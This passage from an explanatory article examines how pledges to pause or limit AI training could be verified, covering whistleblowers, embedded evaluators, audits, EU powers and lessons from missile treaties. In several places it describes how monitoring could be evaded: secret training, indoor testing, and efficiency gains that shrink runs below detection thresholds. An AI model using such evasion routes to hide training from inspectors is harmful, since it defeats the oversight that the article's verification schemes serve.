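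In practice, each person's chance of talking is not independent of the others', because a group chosen for loyalty may contain nobody who would talk. Secret training may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was already leading about a quarter of its AI research and development. Whistleblowing could therefore become less reliable just as secret training becomes more worrying.

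Governments can encourage reporting by paying whistleblowers. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at the sites it covers. Interviews can expose inconsistent accounts, but they are less useful when people lie well, and scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening people.

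Employees are probably the best source available now for checking a company's pledge, since they can report on code, training and internal use without any new technology. They need a way to raise concerns that is outside their employer's control. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn shows why, whichever account of it is correct.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to observe training, speak to staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. An outsider would need these kinds of access to check a pause.

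Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture may do the job well, but it has a reason not to upset a business partner. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

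The two developers and the evaluators have also argued over what evaluators may publish. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have softened its position. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it kept the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports and would remove only confidential information. It also said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

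The companies reasonably worry that an evaluator who learns how one developer trains its models could take that knowledge to a rival. But a report on a pause need not reveal trade secrets. An evaluator could write, "The company stopped all the runs it said it would stop, from 20 September to 1 October," which would answer the public's main question without describing the model. The evaluator's contract could guarantee the right to publish such a finding, even if it let the company redact technical details.

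### Audits and official powers

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, presented an accord on AI safety at the White House. NPR reported that the companies promised to monitor what their systems could do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, so a company could refuse an auditor access to its records without breaking the law. It is also unclear who would finance the auditors. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said the problem was partly money and evaluators needed "a viable business model". OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

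The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and seek access to the source code. It can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine companies that refuse to cooperate. But the Act does not limit the size of training runs, and it generally does not cover models kept for internal use. The Commission could investigate a risky model on the European market much more easily than it could check an American company's promise to stop training one.

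The United States and China are at a much earlier stage. Axios reported that in September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, with another exchange due by November. Such a channel would let one government ask the other about a suspicious event, but neither would have to open a data centre to inspectors. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The different names do no harm in a dialogue, but a treaty limiting superintelligence would have to define the term.

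### Where the comparison with missiles holds and fails

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of scarce chips and a large supply of electricity. These are easier to find than a truck-mounted missile in a forest. They do not have to move, and the location of a large data centre is usually known. Inspectors could therefore count chips without the military danger that comes with revealing where mobile missiles are.

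Inspecting AI systems could expose the models themselves, and anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. An inspector who counts covered warheads at a Russian base, by contrast, cannot leave with one. Many of the proposals therefore try to check computations without showing them to the inspector. Copying also means that counting models would not work the way counting missiles did, because a developer can make any number of copies of a model, while a missile with a serial number can be in only one place. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a ban on using an existing model would be harder to check than a ban on training it.

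AI chips also have many legitimate uses, so no government is likely to give them all up the way the parties to the INF Treaty gave up whole classes of launchers. The same chips can train a banned model or serve a permitted one. The SS-16 and SS-20 posed a similar problem because they apparently shared a launcher, but a chip can switch between training and serving models within minutes.

Timing and testing also favour the cheater. The Krasnoyarsk radar took years to build, so the United States could object long before it worked. The training run in the example takes 100 days, so an annual inspection might find it only after the model was finished. A developer can test a model indoors, while a new missile needs flight tests that foreign radars can track.

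Limits on training will become harder to check if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. If a better method cut the computing needed by a factor of ten, the run in the example would need 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, well below the size at which the satellite test was reliable. The run would also be legal under a limit of 10²⁶ operations. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to monitor many more sites.

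They could also restrict the research that makes training cheaper, but this research is even harder to observe. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would still need big data centres to find out which ones are useful.

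### Can the technical problems be solved in time?

Scher and Thiergart think countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even soon, with enough political will. They also found that most of the methods they studied needed years of development. Both can be true because inspectors with generous access can often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but warned that cheaters could probably get around monitoring on and around the chips until research is much further along. *Introducing Plan A* puts the technology for monitoring declared data centres one to two years away.

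Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that even with better monitoring, each side would still have to trust the original declarations, the inspectors, the equipment and whoever settled disputes. Monitoring also would not give either government a reason to stay in the agreement if the balance of power changed. The end of New START's inspections supports this argument, but the treaty also shows that rivals who don't trust each other much can learn a great deal about each other's forces while an agreement lasts.

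The prospects for verification also depend on which AI systems an agreement covers. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is fairly optimistic that research now could make future agreements cheaper and safer to verify, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. An agreement can place an inspector in a data centre and a tap on its cables, but few armed forces would accept such close monitoring of their drones.
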